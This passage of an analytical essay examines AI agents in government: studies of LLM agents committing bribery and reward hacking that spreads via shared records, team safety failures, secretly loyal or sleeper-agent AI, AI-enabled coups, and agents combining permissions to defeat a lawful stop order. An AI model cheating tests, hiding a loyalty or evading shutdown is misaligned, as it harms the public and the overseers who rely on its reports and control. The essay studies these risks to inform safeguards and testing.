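- The "federal" one had 28 and separated the executive, legislature and courts, as the United States does.

Another AI model then searched the transcripts for corruption. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of runs with at least one governance failure, and the second is the percentage with severe corruption, such as serious bribery or embezzlement.

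| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 50 | 30 / 10 | 75 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost everywhere. This is right for the top two rows, Claude and GPT-5 mini. Changing the constitution moved Claude's failure rate by 70 percentage points and GPT-5 mini's by 58, while the two models never differed by more than 48 points under the same constitution. But the exception excludes the models that made the most difference to the failure rate. Under the "socialist" constitution, failure rates ranged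 from 10 percent to 100 percent across models. Vedanta and Kumaraguru attribute the worst results to greater capability. That fits the smaller Qwen models but can't explain why Claude, which is much more capable than any of them, did best.

The results are also of little help in choosing a constitution. Claude failed most often under the "federal" one, which had an audit office, two legislative chambers and a supreme court. Perhaps the agents were imitating what they had read about American politics. Removing the names of the regimes made little difference to GPT-5 mini, but it could presumably still recognize the setting from a list of offices that includes a Politburo or a Federal Reserve.

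The results are also less reliable than they appear. Most cells contain ten runs, and a model that never fails in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of about 31 percent. Each run produced about 150 segments of text, and one bad segment made the whole run count as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one segment in 200, more than half of honest runs would count as failures. In a sample of 200 segments, human annotators agreed with 82 percent of the judge's flags, and the judge missed about a quarter of the cases the annotators identified.

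Vedanta and Kumaraguru say that light safeguards, such as a charter banning bribes and collusion, help in some settings but don't reliably prevent severe failures. Their table comparing the safeguards contains no results, so this is only their impression. The study is most useful for showing that a model can behave well in one institution and badly in another, so a government has to test a model in the post it will hold.

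### How cheating spreads between agents

Most offices have several officials, who watch what their colleagues get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed several tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task honestly.

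Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. A third of team members cheated before the record contained anything, and Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

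Catching the cheat only partly deterred further cheating. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. A cheat in the record seems to suggest that the rule is not serious and also to show how to break it. Rejecting the cheat corrects the first impression, but agents can still see the method.

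Warnings worked well if they came before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted. One warning from an honest agent then cut cheating from 76 to 15 percent, and a second cut it to about 3 percent. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat was marked "accepted" in the record, compared with 20 percent when it was unmarked. This gives anyone who runs a team of AI officials a reason to let objections reach the whole team before a decision becomes final.

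Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Regularly replacing AI agents may therefore have some of the benefits of rotating officials, provided that the new agent doesn't inherit the old one's full record.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't inevitably spread. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems, so it remains unclear whether an accepted bribe or a forged permit would spread in the same way, but the mechanism requires only a shared record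 and a supervisor who approves the wrong thing.

### Why teams act less safely, and which roles helped

A team can also do harm without any member breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because even a perfect program would treat 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharge the rest at $500 each, for an average of $1,445. Each attempt therefore showed how much safety the builders were willing to give up to save money.

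Software written by teams of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of cases than software written by a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A government can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

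Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why. Members of a team did their own parts but were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. In human organisations, this is called diffusion of responsibility. These three differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

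Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the improvement over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, after adjusting for differences between models.

| Arrangement | Improvement over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points |
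| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole result and was allowed to change anyone's work. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical clients. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command made teams of Opus 4.1 agents do better than the single agent.

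This arrangement would be risky for a government, because a plotter would most want to control the agent that can change everyone's work, perhaps by building in a secret loyalty. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative agents, all of them Claude models, so their results don't show how a team would cope with a treacherous lead. A lead that can stop a decision but can't make one alone would be a less tempting target, although nobody has tested whether it would work as well.

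Adding agents as checks has limits because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Three independent auditors that each miss a fraud 30 percent of the time will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it nearly 30 percent of the time. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites research in which shared errors let a majority of agents suppress a correct minority. It also cites an Anthropic finding that groups of agents fail to pool evidence that each holds privately, and that telling them about a hierarchy changed little.

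### What a test for government should ask

No agent in these experiments could lose a post, face a court or do lasting damage to anyone, which could bias the results in either direction. Real courts might deter the people who give an AI official its instructions. But real stakes would also give those people reasons to pressure it, or to keep replacing it until they found a more agreeable system, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show the effect.

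Nobody in these tests was trying to take over a government, either. Even ordinary bribery has hardly been studied. *Social Influence Pressure* found no earlier study in which someone who disputes an AI agent's judgment offers an inducement to the person the agent works for. A contractor might use this tactic to get around an honest AI auditor.

Existing measures of flattery also need careful interpretation. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 cases that a popular benchmark had counted as flattery and found that the model had been right to change its answer in nine. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something, and that researchers often rely on AI judges without checking their ratings against human ones.

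A useful test before deployment would put the whole system, including its human users, in a realistic copy of the office and ask:

- Do rivals get the same answer? Testers can send the same file in the names of officials from different factions, with and without their stated opinions, and count how often the conclusion changes.
- Does the system yield to evidence and resist rank? The test needs good and bad objections from superiors, colleagues and outsiders, because a system that never changed its mind would pass a test of flattery alone.
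- How much bad news reaches the top? Testers can plant a known failure in the raw files and check whether it is still there in the minister's summary, after every human and AI layer has handled it.
- What does the system do if it believes that its grader wants something unlawful? This probably requires the developer's help, since a model may recognise a conflict in its instructions as a test.
- Does it refuse an order that exceeds the office's legal powers, and report the order to someone who can act on it? The order should sometimes come from the head of government, and sometimes with an inducement.
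- What happens after one violation succeeds? Testers can place an accepted breach in the shared record and see how many agents copy it, and whether an honest agent's warning arrives in time.
- Who answers for the whole result, and what happens if that person or agent fails or works for someone else?
- How rare a failure could the test have missed? It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, and a new version of the model starts the count again.

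## How AI could reduce the number of people needed for a takeover

Whether an AI official would refuse an unlawful order matters because human refusals have stopped many takeovers. Seizing a government takes many people to guard the parliament, detain the opposition and keep paying salaries, and any of them can stall, walk away or warn somebody. A larger group is also harder to keep secret and more expensive to reward.

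Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this need spreads power through a society. It argues that AI which outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without those people, including in established democracies.

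### What soldiers expect one another to do

The people a plotter needs usually watch one another before choosing a side. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

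Suppose a colonel has to choose a side. If he joins the coup and it fails, he goes to prison, which he counts as a loss of 100. If he stays loyal and it succeeds, he loses his command, which he counts as a loss of 50. Joining is better for him only if he thinks the coup has more than a two-thirds chance of success. If every colonel faces the same losses and puts the chance at 70 percent, they all join, and the coup probably succeeds. If they hear that one brigade has refused and lower their estimate to 60 percent, they all stay loyal and it probably fails, even though none of them has changed his opinion of the government.

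Ghanaian officers gave Singh much the same account. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they backed the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. This would explain why coups are rarely bloody. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes Singh as finding that officers don't want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause. Officers' preference for the likely winner would also explain why plotters announce that the military has taken over when only one faction has moved. Singh told WNYC Studios, in *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that such claims are usually premature and meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations".

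Orbach's hardest case is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed although the top military officers supported it. He recounts how Russian president Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were losing their troops. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and called off the attack on parliament.

Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach doubts that ideology matters as little elsewhere. In Japan in February 1936, undecided officers had begun to think that a group of rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebels down, and few officers would defy a man they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters held a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge adds a case from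 Ghana, where loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters of 1967.

These cases limit Singh's theory more than they refute it. Officers could tell from the emperor's order who was going to win, but only because they already accepted his authority. A government under attack therefore needs someone whose word its officers will accept and a way for that person to reach them within hours. The South Korean assembly's vote against martial law probably worked partly in this way, since it showed every commander that the president's own party was divided.

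### From a hundred people to ten

Suppose a takeover needs 100 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each would comply with probability 0.97. If they decide independently, all 100 comply about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If AI systems do the work of 90 of them, the remaining ten all comply about 74 percent of the time, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

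Singh's account undermines the assumption that people decide independently whether to comply. Suppose that 90 percent of the time everyone expects success, and each person complies with probability 0.999. The rest of the time everyone expects failure, and each complies with probability 0.71. Each person's average probability of complying is still 0.97, but all 100 now comply about 81 percent of the time. Cutting the number to ten raises this only to 89 percent, because everyone's decision depends on the same expectation.

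The assumption that one refusal is enough also matters a great deal. A plotter can often work around a few people who won't cooperate.

| Assumption | Takeover that needs 100 people | Takeover that needs 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, and everyone must comply | 5% | 74% |
| Shared expectations, and everyone must comply | 81% | 89% |
| Independent choices, and one in ten can refuse | over 99% | 97% |

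In the last row, the larger group is slightly more reliable for the plotter, because two refusals stop the small group but not the large one. So a big army or civil service is a strong safeguard only if its members can refuse without first checking what everyone else is doing, and if a refusal blocks part of the plot. For example, an official whose signature is legally required before money moves may be a stronger safeguard than a thousand guards who can each be replaced.

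Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of dependence. If 90 copies replace 90 soldiers, either nearly all of them will obey a given order or nearly all will refuse it. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better barrier than 90 frightened soldiers, but one that reliably obeyed the president would be no barrier. Neither model would change sides on hearing that a brigade had refused, as the colonel does. The time to influence the model is when somebody decides how to train it, possibly years before any crisis.

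### Singular loyalty and the people who carry out orders

A leader could give unlawful orders to AI systems with singular loyalty, which openly obey him above the law or the institution, instead of to soldiers or officials who might refuse. Forethought points out that AI could also weaken strikes by replacing the strikers. After a successful coup, the leader could replace even the allies who helped him with AI.

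AI systems can make a coup easier even if nobody was planning one when they were installed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots obey an illegal order in some circumstances. In another scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and has them prioritise his directives, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign, he keeps replacing staff with AI, and the courts allow it under pressure. The resignations may be honourable, but the people most likely to refuse an unlawful order have already left by the time he gives one.

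Each form of internal competition makes it easier for a leader to replace people with AI. A defence minister who hopes to keep her job will hesitate to say that military robots should sometimes disobey the president, because it sounds as if she doesn't trust him. Insiders who expect to keep their places may welcome seeing others replaced, since a smaller winning coalition leaves more for each member. Vote-buying also becomes a better investment, because a leader who needs a law to permit automation can buy a legislative majority once instead of continuing to pay thousands of people.

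Some governments have already announced large-scale automation. Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates expects AI agents to take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These are politicians' statements and may come to little. Russian state media provides a smaller but more telling example. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state broadcaster RT, has since said that some of its presenters don't exist, and was pleased that the police would never search their homes.

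### Secret loyalty and the people who approve a system

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the law or the public while it advances the interests of one person or group. The secrecy prevents refusals by people who would object if they knew about this loyalty, such as the general who accepts a weapon for service, the legislator who votes to fund it and the engineer who tests it.

Forethought considers the heads of AI projects the greatest danger here, particularly once they have replaced their staff with AI systems that obey them. A chief executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help design its successor, and the loyalty could eventually spread to systems that an army buys. Each person recruited into a conspiracy makes it riskier because he or she might confess. Copying a model adds no human witnesses, although it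 gives auditors more chances to find the hidden behaviour.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, so hidden dispositions are possible. A loyalty that survives several generations of retraining, passes an army's tests and then works during a takeover would be much harder to achieve, and no one has demonstrated the whole sequence. Forethought replies that a developer far ahead of its overseers could hide things they have no means of finding, which is plausible but depends on the size of the lead.

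Secretly loyal AI also weakens the checks that rivals place on one another. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the other members of a group can expel one who is becoming too strong, if they notice in time. A minister whose faction secretly controls the army's AI looks no stronger than he did last year, so nobody has a reason to move against him. Testers who know that their superiors want the system delivered on schedule may help him by telling those superiors what they want to hear. And if a five-member panel certifies military software, he needs only three votes, far fewer people than he would have to win over in an officer corps.

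The plotters may also be deceived. Forethought notes that developers might unknowingly fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. A coup that relied on such a system could succeed for a while, until the system took power from the plotters.

### Exclusive access and the experts who would say no

Someone plotting a takeover without AI needs weapons engineers, security experts and constitutional lawyers, any of whom can refuse to help or might go to the press. If a few people have exclusive access to AI that can do this work, the specialists can no longer block the plot by refusing. Exclusive access also weakens the people who might resist, because they have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

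Unlike the two kinds of loyalty, exclusive access doesn't require a government to deploy any AI. A ministry could test every system in its own offices and still be exposed to one running in a company's data centre or a restricted government project. Forethought expects that company executives or officials could claim sole use of the most capable systems on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person would have millions of AI systems working for him. They could advise him on which loyalties to build into other systems and help him hide those loyalties, so exclusive access makes the other two risks worse. He might not need to overpower the army, since small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the military didn't intervene, as Singh's theory would predict.

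All three risks depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025. The gap has narrowed since. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, was too dangerous for general release, and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. This precaution was sensible, but it let one company decide who could protect themselves first, and a government or a faction could put pressure on whoever makes that choice.

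People inside the circle, like members of a small winning coalition, have an incentive to keep others out, since each newcomer dilutes their advantage. They can still admit a wavering legislator as a favour and shut her out again if she votes against them. Flattery also helps to keep the circle closed, because the head of state probably already thinks that only she can be trusted with such a system, and an aide can reinforce that belief.

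### Who would still have to obey

The political scientist Jie Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that surveillance does not replace enforcers. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to make the arrest, and a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran offers some evidence that AI surveillance is a poor substitute for men willing to shoot. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian wrote with Jason Anastasopoulos, describes how the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. The cameras neither ended the disobedience nor prevented millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than thirty thousand people may have died. It found enough men willing to shoot, so the public can't rely on enforcers to refuse such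 orders.

While enforcers are still human, AI also makes it more dangerous for them to refuse orders. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't see everything they do. AI tools that combine scattered records let leaders identify and punish the disloyal. Gunitsky gives an early example from China, where a system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching. Although their motive was ugly, their resistance shows that officials can sometimes defeat surveillance as a group when no individual could safely resist it.

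If machines make the arrests, most of Lian's objection disappears. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes police work moving steadily in that direction, and expects AI-governed robots to go from supporting human officers to arresting dissidents themselves. The rest of the objection concerns the engineers who maintain the machines. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up selling the throne. A ruler can't judge these engineers' work, so he might never know if they delayed an alert or degraded a camera feed at a critical moment.

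Gunitsky's evidence that rulers feel this dependence is Russia's response to the flight of IT specialists in 2022, which included conscription deferments, tax exemptions for their firms and subsidised mortgages. Many governments will also have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi under American law. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. A foreign supplier that can switch off a ruler's systems is a check on him, but it answers to another state and could also take part in a takeover.

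Engineers are a weaker check than an army because there are few of them and a ruler can pay them well. In the first row of the compliance table, cutting the number of people needed from 100 to ten raised the plotter's chance from 5 to 74 percent. With three people, it would be 91 percent. Gunitsky expects AI to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that AI would soon run itself. If that researcher is right, the last people who could refuse would be those who supply chips and electricity or control a competing force.

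### False alarms inside a small elite

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* raises a different objection, about prediction. Any system that labels people as threats needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose anger builds up, while raising it misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI can't remove it.

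Their main reason is that real threats are rare. Suppose ten people in a population of a million are plotting and the system judges 99 percent of people correctly. It will catch about ten plotters and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Errors also increase when citizens are evasive and officials doctor figures.

China's pandemic controls show how these errors can provoke public resistance. The state's health-code app determined who could travel, and it sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. Public anger grew into nationwide demonstrations that November, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began.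 Economic strain also contributed to that decision.

The arithmetic is different inside a government. If a leader watches 200 senior insiders, ten of whom are plotting, a system that is 99 percent accurate will flag about ten plotters and two innocent people, so more than four in five alarms are real. Insiders who know they are being watched will be careful, which could make the system less accurate. At 80 percent accuracy, it would flag eight plotters and 38 innocent people, so fewer than one in five alarms would be real. But a frightened leader might fire all 46 people anyway. The calibration objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a leader could perfectly control a whole population, but a much weaker reason to think that rivals at the top are safe.

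With automated enforcement, a leader still faces the statistical trade-off, but her mistakes harm her less. Purging 46 officials hurts her if she needs their skills and if their colleagues can retaliate. When AI can do their jobs and guard the building, she loses less by purging the wrong people. Errors would still happen, and a machine that mistook loyal troops for rebels could do enormous damage in minutes.

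### When rivals have AI too

If AI spreads widely, perhaps no one can use it to dominate everyone else. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. The political scientist Molly Roberts was more cautious in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, a conversation with Rory Truex. She expects AI to be like social media, which people once said would be good for democracy. It turned out to help organisers at some times and repressors at others, depending on who used it better.

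The spread of AI directly weakens only one of Forethought's three risks, exclusive access, which ends if the legislature, the courts and the opposition have systems as good as the president's. The army's robots may still obey one man or have a hidden loyalty. Spread also makes tools for attacking computer systems available to more potential plotters. A short period of exclusive access followed by wide release, as Anthropic intended with Mythos, is meant to let defenders benefit before attackers catch up.

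How far this objection holds once enforcement is automated depends on what the ruler's rivals control. Activists who use AI to expose a bribe still need somebody to act on the news, and in Peru the exposure of Montesinos worked because Fujimori was already weak. If the ruler no longer needs the people who are outraged, they have less leverage, however well they organise. In a post on a coup attempt in Lesotho, Singh argues that armed actors matter most in the short term. He thinks the attempt failed because South Africa returned the prime minister under armed police escort, regardless of public opinion. On that view, an opposition that uses AI only to persuade and organise people could not stop a president whose robots obey him. A rival who commands separate armed forces or can cut off computing power still matters, even if the president's enforcement is automated.

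### Losing control of the computers

Lawful authorities could also lose control through a set of permissions that each looked reasonable when different offices granted them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) works through a small example by hand. A government has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI program to stop. Five AI agents run the infrastructure it uses, with separate duties such as scheduling work, defending the network and restoring interrupted services. During an emergency, four different offices have each approved one extra power for the agents, each for a legitimate purpose.

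No agent can defeat the stop order alone from the normal starting position, but ten of the 31 possible groups of the five agents, counting single agents, can get the program running again. In the simplest case, the scheduling agent makes a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and the agent responsible for continuity of service restarts it, with both following their rules. Similarly, no single emergency power is enough to defeat the order, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. If an earlier emergency has left the right conditions in place, the continuity agent can defeat the order alone.

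Sahoo and Shenk call it compute-sovereignty capture when a control that the civilian authorities had declared indispensable fails and those authorities have no independent way to restore it. They keep their legal powers and may still own the hardware. In one version of the example, the official record still shows the stop as in force after the agents' rules have voided it.

The lawful government might lose control of its AI agents while they remain perfectly obedient to a faction or a supplier. This differs from the usual worry that humans will lose control of AI. Testing whether people can still correct the system would then give false reassurance, unless the testers also checked who those people were.

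A faction that wanted this outcome could make separate bargains instead of building a coalition. In the example, each of the two dangerous pairs of emergency powers involves two approving offices, and neither office would need to know what the other had agreed to. An official who noticed the combination would have to tell several superiors that their decisions, though reasonable individually, were a mistake together, which few ambitious people want to do.

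The example shows that reviewing agents or powers one at a time can miss a danger that reviewing them all together would find. It contains no code or experiment, and its agents follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan. Sahoo and Shenk say explicitly that it doesn't show how often such failures would occur or demonstrate any political outcome.

A faction that gained control in this way might never need to attempt a coup. Announcing one would force officers and officials to choose sides, and some might oppose the faction. If ministers remain in office and records show that the system has accepted their orders, nobody is asked to support the faction or has an occasion to refuse. A government could find out whether it had lost control only by occasionally ordering an important system to stop and checking, through a channel the agents can't alter, that it has stayed off.

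## Is controlling internal competition necessary to prevent a takeover?

The offices in that example weren't plotting anything, yet together they made it possible for the government to lose its computers. If ordinary rivalry and bargaining can do this, a government may have to control internal competition itself, as well as look for plotters. The argument that it must has four steps:

1. The people and factions that compete best inside a government tend to reach its highest offices.
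2. AI strengthens this selection, because it makes good competitors more effective.
3. Someone can compete very well without sharing the government's purposes.
4. A government that keeps choosing its leaders in this way will sooner or later choose a person, or an AI system, that does not share its purposes and that nobody can remove.

It would follow that a government can prevent a takeover only by controlling the selection.

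Competition has led to outcomes that people didn't want. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Similarly, a cabinet could fill up with people who are excellent at winning promotion, even if nobody wanted a cabinet like that.

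In addition to his example of Rome, Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of the human body. A body seems to have total control over its cells, yet some of them turn cancerous and harm it by multiplying. He describes the immune system and the ageing mechanisms that help to control cancer as an "internal alignment tax", and suspects that people die of cancer or old age because this tax eventually gets too high. A government's equivalent would be auditors, inspectors, courts, and the time that officials spend watching one another, and it would always need them.

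The tax may also rise as a government grows. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tells a parable about a wise king whose neighbours flock to join him. Each new subject helps defend the kingdom against foreigners but not against the nobles, one of whom poisons the king and rules in his name. The number of pairs of officials who might conspire also grows faster than the number of officials. Ten officials form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, or 110 times as many.

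Duvenaud was talking about empires and a possible world government, and said he had "very weak intuitions" about what would win at that level. Cancer is also an awkward example to use in arguing for control of competition in general, because a healthy body suppresses cancer for decades while letting its other cells divide, and it would soon die if it stopped all cell division.

### How much AI strengthens the selection

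AI makes the best competitor more likely to win only if it widens that person's lead. Suppose two candidates for party leader have political skill of 2 and 1, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to skill. The better candidate wins 67 percent of the time. If both get an AI system that adds 10, they have 12 and 11, and the better candidate's chance falls to 52 percent. If only the better candidate gets the system, that chance rises to 92 percent. If only the weaker candidate gets it, the weaker candidate wins 85 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, unequal access to AI affects who wins much more than political talent does.

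Selection also takes time. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, the practices that suit one period have little time to spread before the next begins, which is why generals can be said to fight the last war. Politicians who excel at current methods may lose their advantage when the methods change. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will gradually produce a ruling class of expert schemers. It is a weaker reason to doubt that there will be a takeover, because a single victory may be enough to achieve one.

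Competition can also change the people who take part in it. *Human empowerment in an AI society* notes that fierce competition can force people to abandon their values to stay competitive. But democracies also choose their leaders through competition, and voters may reward honesty. Whether the winners share the government's purposes depends on what the competition rewards.

Much of the argument depends on a takeover happening "sooner or later," which is not inevitable if the risk from each leadership contest falls fast enough. If every contest has a 2 percent chance of producing a takeover, a government has a 64 percent chance of suffering one within 50 contests. But if the risk starts at 2 percent and halves after each contest because the government learns from it, the chance that a takeover ever happens is only about 4 percent.

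### Would rulers let themselves lose control?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that competition alone would make a ruling group lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he considers a future in which developers have solved misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A few dozen people would then run the leading states and AI companies. Each could ask a truthful AI system whether they would lose their position on the current course, and would have strong reason to change course if so. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, anyone who broke an agreement could expect retaliation.

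Davidson thinks there are coherent stories in which all humans lose power even after misalignment is solved. He guesses these are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to understand a gradual loss of control better as it unfolds, and to have AI's help responding to it.

Repeated dealings make cooperation easier. Suppose two faction leaders decide every year whether to hand more of their work to AI systems they barely understand. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both go ahead, each gets 1. If only one goes ahead, that leader gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. But suppose each leader values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year, and once either goes ahead, both will go ahead every year after that. Holding back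 every year is then worth 30 in total to each leader, while going ahead first is worth 14.

The calculation changes if breaking the agreement might end the contest permanently. A leader who gets 5 every year forever has 50 in total, so he does better by breaking the agreement if his chance of permanent victory is above about 44 percent. Retaliation deters a leader only if he expects his rivals to survive, so cooperation is least reliable when a takeover is within reach.

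Davidson's reply also offers governments limited reassurance. He disputes that *all* humans would lose power, but he readily accepts that power may end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. If he is right, competition is less likely to displace everyone at the top, but one of them could still displace the others. That would already be a top-level takeover if nobody could lawfully reverse that person's control.

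### Leaders, institutions and advisers

In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Kulveit rejected the idea that dozens of people control states and large companies. He argued that the person nominally in charge is often more the institution's servant than its master. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs duties in about the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say over the duties and could use the money. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

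Kulveit thinks AI would force a government to choose whom its systems serve. If they serve the state in general, human leaders may end up rubber-stamping decisions. If they serve one person, such as the president, the country is moving from a republic to a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee that they could end up rubber-stamping decisions and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

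A president who can change the goals of the government's AI on her own has its sole loyalty, which makes a self-coup easier, but one who can't change them at all may be a figurehead. A constitutional government would need to let elected leaders correct the systems, but only jointly and within the law.

Duvenaud agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent failures of cooperation, but he asked why leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. One answer, from Egorov and Sonin, is that insecure rulers avoid competent advisers because they could betray them. Davidson had given another answer while trying to make the best case against his own view. He said that states might want AI that flatters their motives, and that companies might stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, until even their own executives had no access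 to it.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. Developers have to make AI truthful on questions where people can check the answers, and he thinks this honesty may carry over to other questions. He also conceded that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. They might miss a ruler's gradual loss of control, for example, since she could be comfortable and seem in charge throughout.

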